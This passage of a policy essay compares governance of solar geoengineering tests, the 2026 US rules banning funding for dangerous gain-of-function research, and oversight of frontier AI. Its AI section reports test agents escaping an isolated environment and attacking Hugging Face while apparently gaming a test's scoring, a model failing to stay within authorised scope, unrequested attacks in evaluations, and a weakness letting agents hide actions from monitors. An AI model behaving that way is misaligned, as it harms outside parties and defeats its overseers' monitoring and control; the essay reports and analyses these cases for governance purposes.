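| 2010 biodiversity decision | Allowed | Allowed only in a "controlled setting", after an assessment | Not until the science and the risks justify it |
| Proposed non-use agreement | No public money for developing the technology | Banned | Banned |
| EU Council's position | No new limits | Still under discussion | Moratorium |
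| Florida's ban | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Permits with stage gates | Allowed | Allowed case by case | Needs a separate decision |

### How stage gates can fail

Supporters of permits often compare them to the approval of new medicines. Erbach describes a proposal to run outdoor tests in several stages, like clinical trials, starting with small quantities. The comparison works for the early stages, when researchers are looking for obvious problems, but not for the later ones. Drug trials can compare volunteers who take the medicine with others who take a placebo, but researchers have no second planet to use as a control, and people can't withdraw from a trial of the atmosphere.

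Lock-in can undermine a series of review gates even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose a bad programme has to pass four gates, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. Its chance of passing all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But by the later gates, more people have jobs and money at stake. If the chances of stopping it fall from 50% at the first gate to 30%, 10% and 5% at the next three, its chance of getting through becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 30%. That is slightly worse than having only two gates that each keep a 50% chance of stopping it, which would let it through 25% of the time.

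One remedy is to set the conditions before anybody knows the results. Another is to give the decision to people who gain nothing from the programme continuing. The SPICE panel served this purpose when it held back a test that was already safe and legal. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended that a research programme include "exit ramps", meaning agreed reasons to end it, such as evidence of an unacceptable risk.

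A research plan also makes the purpose of each test clearer. In September 2026 the non-profit Reflective published a list of 45 research activities, which it chose by working backwards from the decision whether to use stratospheric aerosol injection or rule it out. In Gruener (2026), *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, the organisation complains that teams and funders have pursued separate questions in no particular order. A funder could use the list to refuse an experiment that wouldn't affect the decision. However, a long list of unfinished activities could also become a reason to continue the research.

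### The case for research and the case for non-use

Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, has been one of the main defenders of research. In 2024 he and four colleagues published a reply to the non-use proposal. They argue that emissions cuts may come too slowly to prevent severe harm, in which case some government will probably consider solar geoengineering. A ban on research would not stop that government from wanting to act, but it would remove evidence that could guide or restrain it. The ban would also mainly restrict countries that respect such rules, so the most careful governments might know least when they had to respond to another country's plan. They also argue that the claim that nobody could ever govern the technology is a prediction, and should be studied like any other.

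Much of this is a convincing argument for modelling, monitoring and research on governance. It is a weaker argument for releasing material outdoors, because a government could learn a lot about another country's plan from models and satellites. Supporters can rightly answer that the models need better measurements of particles, and that some of these can only be made outdoors, but this justifies particular experiments rather than outdoor research in general.

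The best case for non-use rests on how long the technology would have to run. Erbach expects that even with ambitious emissions cuts, stratospheric aerosol injection would have to continue for around a century. Governments would have to keep cooperating through wars, recessions and changes of regime, and a sudden stop would cause rapid warming. If no institution could manage that, the technology would be dangerous even if the particles worked perfectly, so testing the particles could not show that it was safe to use. Governments would also find it easiest to agree on a ban now, while few people's jobs and profits depend on the technology.

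Parson's side can reply that a ban helps only if the likely users accept it. The African governments that support non-use are not the ones most able to build a fleet of high-altitude aircraft. Symes, who directs ARIA's programme, adds that the risks of research must be weighed against the risks of the 2.8°C or more of warming he expects under current policies. A country could probably hide a one-kilogram test but not hundreds of flights a day, so a ban on deployment would be much easier to enforce than a ban on small experiments. The EU is already preparing for that kind of enforcement. Mathur reports that it has opened a €35 million tender for research on detecting interventions and tracing their source.

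Parson and David Keith proposed a compromise in *Science* in 2013. Governments would declare a moratorium on anything large enough to affect the climate noticeably, and allow very small experiments to proceed publicly under ordinary rules. The two size limits would be far enough apart that nobody could cross from one to the other by accident.

This seems better than either a complete ban or complete freedom, but the amount of material released is a poor measure on its own. The SPICE test would have released only water, but it was a trial of equipment whose main use would be to deliver particles. SCoPEx would eventually have released particles, but mainly to study how they behaved. Equipment for large-scale use brings deployment closer and alarms other governments, so it should face stricter review than a kilogram of dust released for measurement. The strongest reason to permit a small release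 is that it might rule something out, so permits for such releases should go only to teams that have said in advance which result would do so.

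## Funding rules for dangerous biological research

American officials have far more experience with permits and bans for pathogen research than anyone has with them for solar geoengineering. Since 2012 they have overseen risky experiments mainly by attaching conditions to federal research money. A scientist who breaks them may lose her grants but usually hasn't committed a crime. Until recently, the conditions mostly required extra review and precautions, but in July 2026 the government refused to pay for some experiments at all.

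### From a list of pathogens to a ban

The first of these rules appeared in March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. Federal agencies had to search the research they funded for projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. Officials and researchers then had to agree on precautions. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government released two more documents on risky pathogens in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their voluntary pause. One was a proposal to make universities do similar checks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy finalized it in 2014 with its *Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action*.

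In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause covered 21 projects at first, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later let ten go ahead. The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017, and a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began weighing the risks and benefits of experiments likely to produce a deadly pathogen that could spread widely among people. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Reason magazine (2025) reports that critics have long argued that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments.

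In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the rules into one policy with two categories of research. The stricter category covered research on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. These projects needed approval from a department-level committee, and researchers had to report on them twice a year instead of once, according to COGR, an association of research universities. The policy covered more studies than the old rules but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times* that the policy deserved an A minus, but he regretted that the public wouldn't get detailed information about the risky projects.

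Universities had a year to prepare for the new policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until they had replaced the policy. The order gave them 120 days to replace it, but they took more than 14 months.

That June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would end support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, suspend the rest, and consider no requests for exceptions. Grant holders had 12 days to search their own projects for anything NIH had missed. NIH paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a 2026 *Science* news report available in translation on the Chinese site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually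 expect it to cause a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other paused projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and didn't use any pathogen directly.

Several experts had warned that the order was vague and too broad, and might stop useful, low-risk studies. The tuberculosis and antibody projects suggest that this warning was justified. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health).

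### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement is the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two conditions that must both be met. The first is that the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes.

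| Outcome | A possible example |
|---|---|
| Making the agent more harmful | Giving a bacterium a toxin it didn't have |
| Weakening immunity or a vaccine | Changing a virus so that existing vaccines no longer protect against it |
| Making the agent resist treatment or escape detection | Breeding bacteria that survive an important antibiotic |
| Making the agent more stable or easier to spread | Adapting a flu virus to pass through the air between mammals |
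| Changing which species or tissues it infects | Adapting a bat virus to human cells |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | Weakening a crop's defences against a fungus |
| Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent | Rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, as American scientists did in 2005 |

These are nearly the same seven effects as in the 2012 rules. But those rules covered only listed agents and led to a review, whereas the new policy covers any biological agent and leads to a ban. A list is easy to apply but misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include, such as a newly discovered virus.

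Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, or losses of trade in an important farm product. Smaller effects on several parts of society can also be significant when combined, and so can the release of dangerous information. Without this requirement, the ban would cover a great deal of harmless biology, including routine student work that makes laboratory bacteria resistant to an antibiotic.

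Research counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research if it "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, with the same possible consequences. Agencies may fund it after an independent review. The two categories differ in how likely the outcome is, or in whether the researcher is aiming for it. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It doesn't define "substantial risk".

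Two experts can agree on an experiment's risk and still classify it differently if they interpret "non-trivial" and "substantial" differently. Suppose one takes "non-trivial" to mean at least 1% and "substantial" to mean at least 10%, while the other puts the thresholds at 5% and 50%. If both think an experiment has a 20% chance of producing a more transmissible virus, the first will call it prohibited and the second will call it reviewable. If both put the chance at 3%, the first will want a review and the second will see no need for one.

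The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. It opens with the statement that some research should not happen "in any circumstance" because its benefits don't outweigh its risks. But according to a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A researcher could take the footnote to mean that a large enough benefit removes an experiment from the prohibited category. An official could reply that the government has already weighed benefits against risks for the whole category.

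Another footnote adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the first outcome. It was needed because creating an organism that has never existed doesn't clearly count as making an organism more harmful. The footnote covers creating the organism, so it shouldn't affect most work on mirror-image drugs. But the policy doesn't define a mirror organism or mention the mirror ribosome, the component that could help both drug developers and anyone trying to build a mirror cell. A cautious university might therefore send a ribosome project for review even if nobody involved intends to make a mirror organism.

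### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants to know how tuberculosis bacteria might become resistant to a new drug. She plans to expose the bacteria to the drug and study the survivors. Drug developers routinely do experiments like this, because doctors need to know how quickly a new drug might stop working.

Before applying for federal money, a researcher who wants to make bacteria resistant to a drug still in development must decide whether her project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and attest to her answer in writing. The project seems to involve the third outcome in the definition, resistance to a clinically useful drug. She could argue that the drug isn't yet "clinically useful", but that argument would fail once doctors began prescribing it.

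Her answer therefore depends on the possible consequences, and one disputed judgement about them could move her project from no special review to a complete ban. If the bacteria would still respond to other drugs, an escape would probably harm few people, and the policy wouldn't restrict the project. If she starts with a strain that already resists the main drugs, an escaped strain could be very hard to treat. A strict official might then classify the project as prohibited, rather than subject to review, because she is deliberately seeking resistance.

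She decides the project might qualify and takes it to her university's review committee. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and the policy encourages universities to include local residents. Together they write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate. All this happens before the funding agency receives the proposal.

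If the agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure it doesn't become dangerous gain-of-function research, as well as precautions such as restricted laboratory access. She might switch to a weakened strain, though it could develop resistance differently from the strains that make people ill. The policy seems to contradict itself here, because under one definition the plan must not be used to allow even potentially dangerous research, yet the purpose of the review is to decide whether such research can go ahead.

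The agency sends the plan to a single independent review body that serves the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in medicine, ethics, biosafety and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the material, "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days if the work is needed for a declared emergency or national security. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. This report may partly answer Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 rules.

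If the review body recommends the project and the agency funds it, the researcher must accept the plan to receive the money. The terms of every award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover up to three times its losses from someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money.

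The university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the risk increases, the researcher must stop and tell the committee, the designated official and the agency. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify them within 24 hours. This duty also applies to researchers whose projects the review body never saw. Unexpected results are common in biology, so a rule that covered only the original proposal would miss many risks that arise during the work.

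She could have avoided most of these steps by attesting that the policy didn't apply. To discourage false answers, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but there is no minimum. NIH makes roughly 10,000 new research grants in a typical year. If most came with a negative attestation, auditing a quarter of them would mean about ten audits every working day, so the actual rate will probably be much lower.

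The penalties are severe enough to matter even if audits are rare. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Failing to recognise unexpected dangerous research can also lead to these penalties, so an honest mistake may be enough. A university that receives $300 million a year would lose $1.5 billion over five years of ineligibility. Even a 1 in 5,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $300,000, as much as a small grant. University administrators therefore have a financial reason to discourage the microbiologist from applying, even if they think her project is legal and safe.

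### Work outside the ban

The ban applies only to federal money, so a company that receives none can still do the prohibited experiments unless another law stops it. Separate federal rules govern who may possess certain listed pathogens, whoever pays for the work. The policy encourages such companies to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later, but a company that never wants federal money has little reason to comply.

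Universities that receive federal money must look for privately funded research of this kind and report it every year. The policy strongly encourages them to stop the dangerous kind but doesn't require them to. The administration acknowledges that banning all such research in the United States would need legislation. CITI Program, a provider of research training, notes that the 2025 order had already called for a separate strategy on research without federal funding.

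Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A federally funded scientist may develop software that designs new viruses, or use it to produce a design, and the ban applies only when a proposal includes making the virus. The exemption protects the many computer studies that help researchers design vaccines, and a design on a computer can't infect anyone. However, someone else could use the design to make the virus, and the policy itself counts the release of dangerous information as a harm.

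The White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening could catch a dangerous design when a customer tries to turn it into a physical molecule, even if that customer has no federal funding.

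From 13 October, a federal standard was due to require companies that screen DNA to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble a known threat. Eleven days before the deadline, officials hadn't issued the promised guidance, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). By late November the government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts praised the rules with reservations in a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The same list includes a *Nature* article by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, who want dual-use policies to take account of AI.

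The White House must review the pathogen policy at least every four years. That could be slow for a field whose software improves every few months. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that oversight needs to be flexible because policy rarely moves as quickly as science.

Federal agencies cannot fund any life-science research in a country of concern, such as China, even if the research is harmless. In other countries with poor oversight, they can fund potentially risky work only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. But U.S. grant rules cannot stop research that another government pays for. HHS encouraged other countries to help end dangerous gain-of-function research.

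Refusing to fund foreign laboratories also means giving up the right to attach conditions to their work. That right may not be worth much if a laboratory ignores the conditions. In 2023 HHS barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years after it failed to hand over records of research that American grants had supported. But a laboratory in a friendly country might accept inspections in return for money, and the policy allows for that. For China, the policy relies on the government to stop dangerous research voluntarily, and nobody would check whether it had. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary restraint alone.

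### Too vague, too lax or too strict

The government argues that some experiments are dangerous enough to rule out in advance. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on this work. He also argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that funders would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. This improves on earlier arrangements, in which the reviewers often belonged to the department that wanted to fund the research. But the new review body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency still makes the decision.

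A long-running dispute about laboratory accidents helps explain why a government might prefer a ban. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that work on highly transmissible flu viruses in one high-containment laboratory might start a pandemic once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch H5N1 study, replied that an infection would spread from his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million, partly because Fouchier accounted for his laboratory's precautions, while Lipsitch and Inglesby used general accident records. A committee cannot convincingly weigh the risks against the benefits when estimates are so far apart.

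A ban is therefore easiest to defend for experiments that could start a pandemic and have modest or doubtful benefits. This argument doesn't cover most tuberculosis research, because researchers have decades of experience with the bacteria and already know that they spread between people. It also doesn't justify stopping antibody studies that use no live pathogen.

Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, is less impressed by this policy than he was by the 2024 one. He told *Science* that the "error bars" for how officials might apply it run from "too permissive to too restrictive" (also quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). A permissive official might decide that an experiment to make bird flu more transmissible carried no "substantial risk" of success and send it for review, while a restrictive one might prohibit the microbiologist's project.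 Lipsitch's criticism is serious because he has wanted tighter rules for years.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is intended to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious diseases. She also told *Science* that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. There is better evidence for a chilling effect than for an intention to cause one. HHS says it will keep supporting research on vaccines and treatments, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from its emergency preparedness office, ASPR, says the policy isn't meant to impede basic or applied research. However, officials can discourage research without meaning to, especially if the penalties are large and the definitions are uncertain.

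The American Society for Microbiology says the prohibited categories are so broad that stopping the work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Better facilities would reduce accidents but wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published method. Segal welcomes the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards.

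Some hospital infection-control specialists have similar doubts. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, director of infection prevention at a California hospital, says that ending this research completely would undermine the country's main defence. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. An independent committee could fill one by judging projects that funders have a reason to approve. Its usefulness will depend on whether agencies follow its advice when they disagree with it.

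### What agencies had issued by December 2026

Accounts of the policy differ because it sets two deadlines for guidance. Departments have 180 days to publish guidance on how they will carry out the policy, including changes to their review processes and funding terms. Funding agencies have 120 days to explain to research institutions what they must do. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) give the 120-day figure. The exact dates depend on whether the count starts from the date on the policy or from its release eight days later.

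| Task | Time allowed | Due, counting from 20 July | Due, counting from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Give institutions guidance and list the foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Publish departments' own guidance and set up university review committees | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

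In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the suspended research as paused and listed no guidance on the new procedure. As of December, agencies do not appear to have published that guidance, the review body's membership or the list of foreign entities, although the first two sets of deadlines had passed. Officials may have made progress in private, but researchers can't follow the new procedure until the guidance is published.

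In August, NIH published a draft of a different policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) and accepted comments until 19 October. The policy would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of the Asilomar conference with rules covering all biological hazards, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work. It concerns how laboratories handle hazards safely, so it won't decide which of the paused projects can resume.

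Those projects must wait for both the departments' guidance and a working review system. If the 180-day deadline applies, officials could meet it and still leave the projects paused until January 2027. A researcher whose three-year grant NIH suspended in June 2025 would have lost half the grant's term by December 2026. The guidance could help such researchers most by classifying sample experiments, including ordinary studies of drug resistance in tuberculosis. Officials could then let harmless projects resume quickly, which would give the review body more time for the few that might start a pandemic.

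## Frontier AI: research that no public funder controls

NIH could pause 40 pathogen projects because it was paying for them. No government agency has that power over frontier AI, because companies pay for most of it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that private investors put about $96 billion into AI worldwide in 2023, while public spending in the United States was $11.7 billion. The sums have grown much larger since then. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. Not all of that is for AI, but AI data centres are the main reason it has risen so fast.

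### Why grant conditions have little hold

Public funders can set conditions on research because researchers need their grants. A company funded by investors and customers can train a model without asking any official, and it doesn't have to publish what it finds. Leech and colleagues say that AI development has "gone dark", and that technical notes that omit even a model's size have replaced fairly complete papers. This leaves journal referees with little to check.

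Training also produces the usable system itself, so there is almost no delay between a result and its use, and ordinary oversight relies on that delay being long. A chemist who finds a promising molecule still faces years of trials before anyone can sell it. When a company finishes training a model, its staff can start using it that day, and copying it costs almost nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its own systems.

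A company can't list a model's abilities in advance. It chooses the data, the computing power and the tasks for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results. Then it tests the model to find out what it can do. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the most dangerous level on its scale for hacking ability. It didn't conclude that Astra had reached that level until 1 September. A grant panel could have guessed that Astra would be better at hacking than earlier models, but not by how much.

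### When a test causes harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out.

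This harm did not require a malicious user or a product on sale. It resembles a laboratory leak, except that the researchers were trying to measure the ability that made the escape possible. They can't easily make such a test safe by weakening the model, because they would then be unable to measure its full ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, according to later tests, the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, which would mean that the research environment was more dangerous than the product.

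OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the company's monitoring, which had concentrated on the models its staff used and the biggest training runs, and hadn't covered every test in which a model used tools. The new monitors track a model's internal activity and its actions, and add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work they cover. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. Staff were expected to pause the work if the alert was serious and they couldn't show within another 30 minutes that it was false.

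An hour is much better than a week, but software can do a lot in an hour. By November OpenAI had also built a control that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and give the order.

The new precautions didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hugging Face was clearly not the only organisation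 affected, though the number doesn't measure how serious the incidents were.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI rates its models under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI put at this level. OpenAI still began releasing it two days after announcing the rating, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

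By contrast, OpenAI held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved a planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later gave the model as an example of one the company had held back to meet its safety standards.

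OpenAI released a model with the worst possible rating and withheld its successor. These decisions can be consistent because the rating measures what a model can do, while a decision to release also depends on who can use it and how it behaves. Limiting access helps against customers who want to attack somebody, but it does much less about a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer.

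OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relied partly on tests of its behaviour. In one, researchers gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, got a less reassuring result. It reported on 28 September that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The Next Web carried these figures. Customers use a different version of Astra from the one the institute tested, but Astra still did better than Sol in one test and worse in the other, so good behaviour in one situation is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

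OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions, but no outside body had to agree before OpenAI released Astra.

The company had reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The rating delayed the release and led to safeguards that, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), might interrupt legitimate work. But calling a product dangerously capable can also help advertise it.

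OpenAI can also change its own rules. AINews quotes a 2025 clause under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A public funder doesn't usually drop its biosafety conditions just because a laboratory elsewhere has none.

### Substitutes for a funder's gate

OpenAI now wants a check before training continues, as well as before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new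 abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft.

Under the proposal, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each could veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of training would answer for safety in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI said in November that it also required safety reviews before a model moved from research to staff use and before release.

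Giving several people a veto is safer than giving it to one person only if they can disagree. Suppose three managers each have a 30% chance of stopping an unsafe run. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three rely on the same misleading test and want the same product to ship, the chance may be little more than 30%.

Outsiders could supply some of that independence. Anthropic promised in September to take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they have started work. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all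 the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Good access helps outsiders find problems, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a run.

The American government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and others reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

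Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mostly does not apply to research until a model goes on the market. A voluntary code of practice covers some risks during development, and OpenAI (2026) has published a framework showing how its practices fit that code and a Californian law.

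On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would come closer to a funder's gate.

| Check | Who decides | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds and pauses | The company | Yes, if the company wants to |
| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | Senior managers, each with a veto | Yes, during reinforcement learning |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, after hearing from outsiders | Not without the company's agreement |
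| White House accord | The companies that signed | Only voluntarily |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Only indirectly, through access to the market |
| Amodei's proposed law | Government bodies or licensed testers | Yes, above set limits |

Amodei's proposed law would require companies to assess risks before internal training as well as before release, and to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, which is useful but much shorter than the one he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

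### What a pause tells rivals

Companies watch one another for signs of their intentions, much as governments do when one of them funds solar geoengineering. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or to hurry. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 10, and if both hurry, each gets 4. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 0. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A expects a payoff of 10p from being careful and 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p, from hurrying. A should therefore be careful if p is above 2/3. A believable sign of caution from B can change A's choice by raising p above that threshold.

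Now suppose that hurrying alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because the first company to build a powerful system takes most of the market. Hurrying is then worth 4 + 8p, which is more than 10p whatever p is. A will hurry even if it trusts B completely, so promises can't help. A fine of more than 4 for hurrying would make being careful the better choice whatever B does.

Amodei seems to think both situations occur. Anthropic relies partly on example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but there is one public case of imitation. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised to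 match the commitment. Amodei's request for a law suggests he doesn't expect example to be enough.

A pause is more believable than a promise because the developer has to give something up. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if progress was poor, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by more than 8% that day, though one day's price is weak evidence of why people bought them.

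Rivals may still misread a pause, for example as a sign of technical trouble. They may also learn from the reason given for it. By announcing that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI told every other laboratory and every government that current methods can produce such a model.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, says that Google kept going and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's models might have been safer or its safeguards better, so the releases don't prove that it was reckless. But its competitors can't easily find out, so they can't tell whether their own caution is worthwhile.

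OpenAI has suggested common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model crosses each one. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and miss some gains in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published and that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

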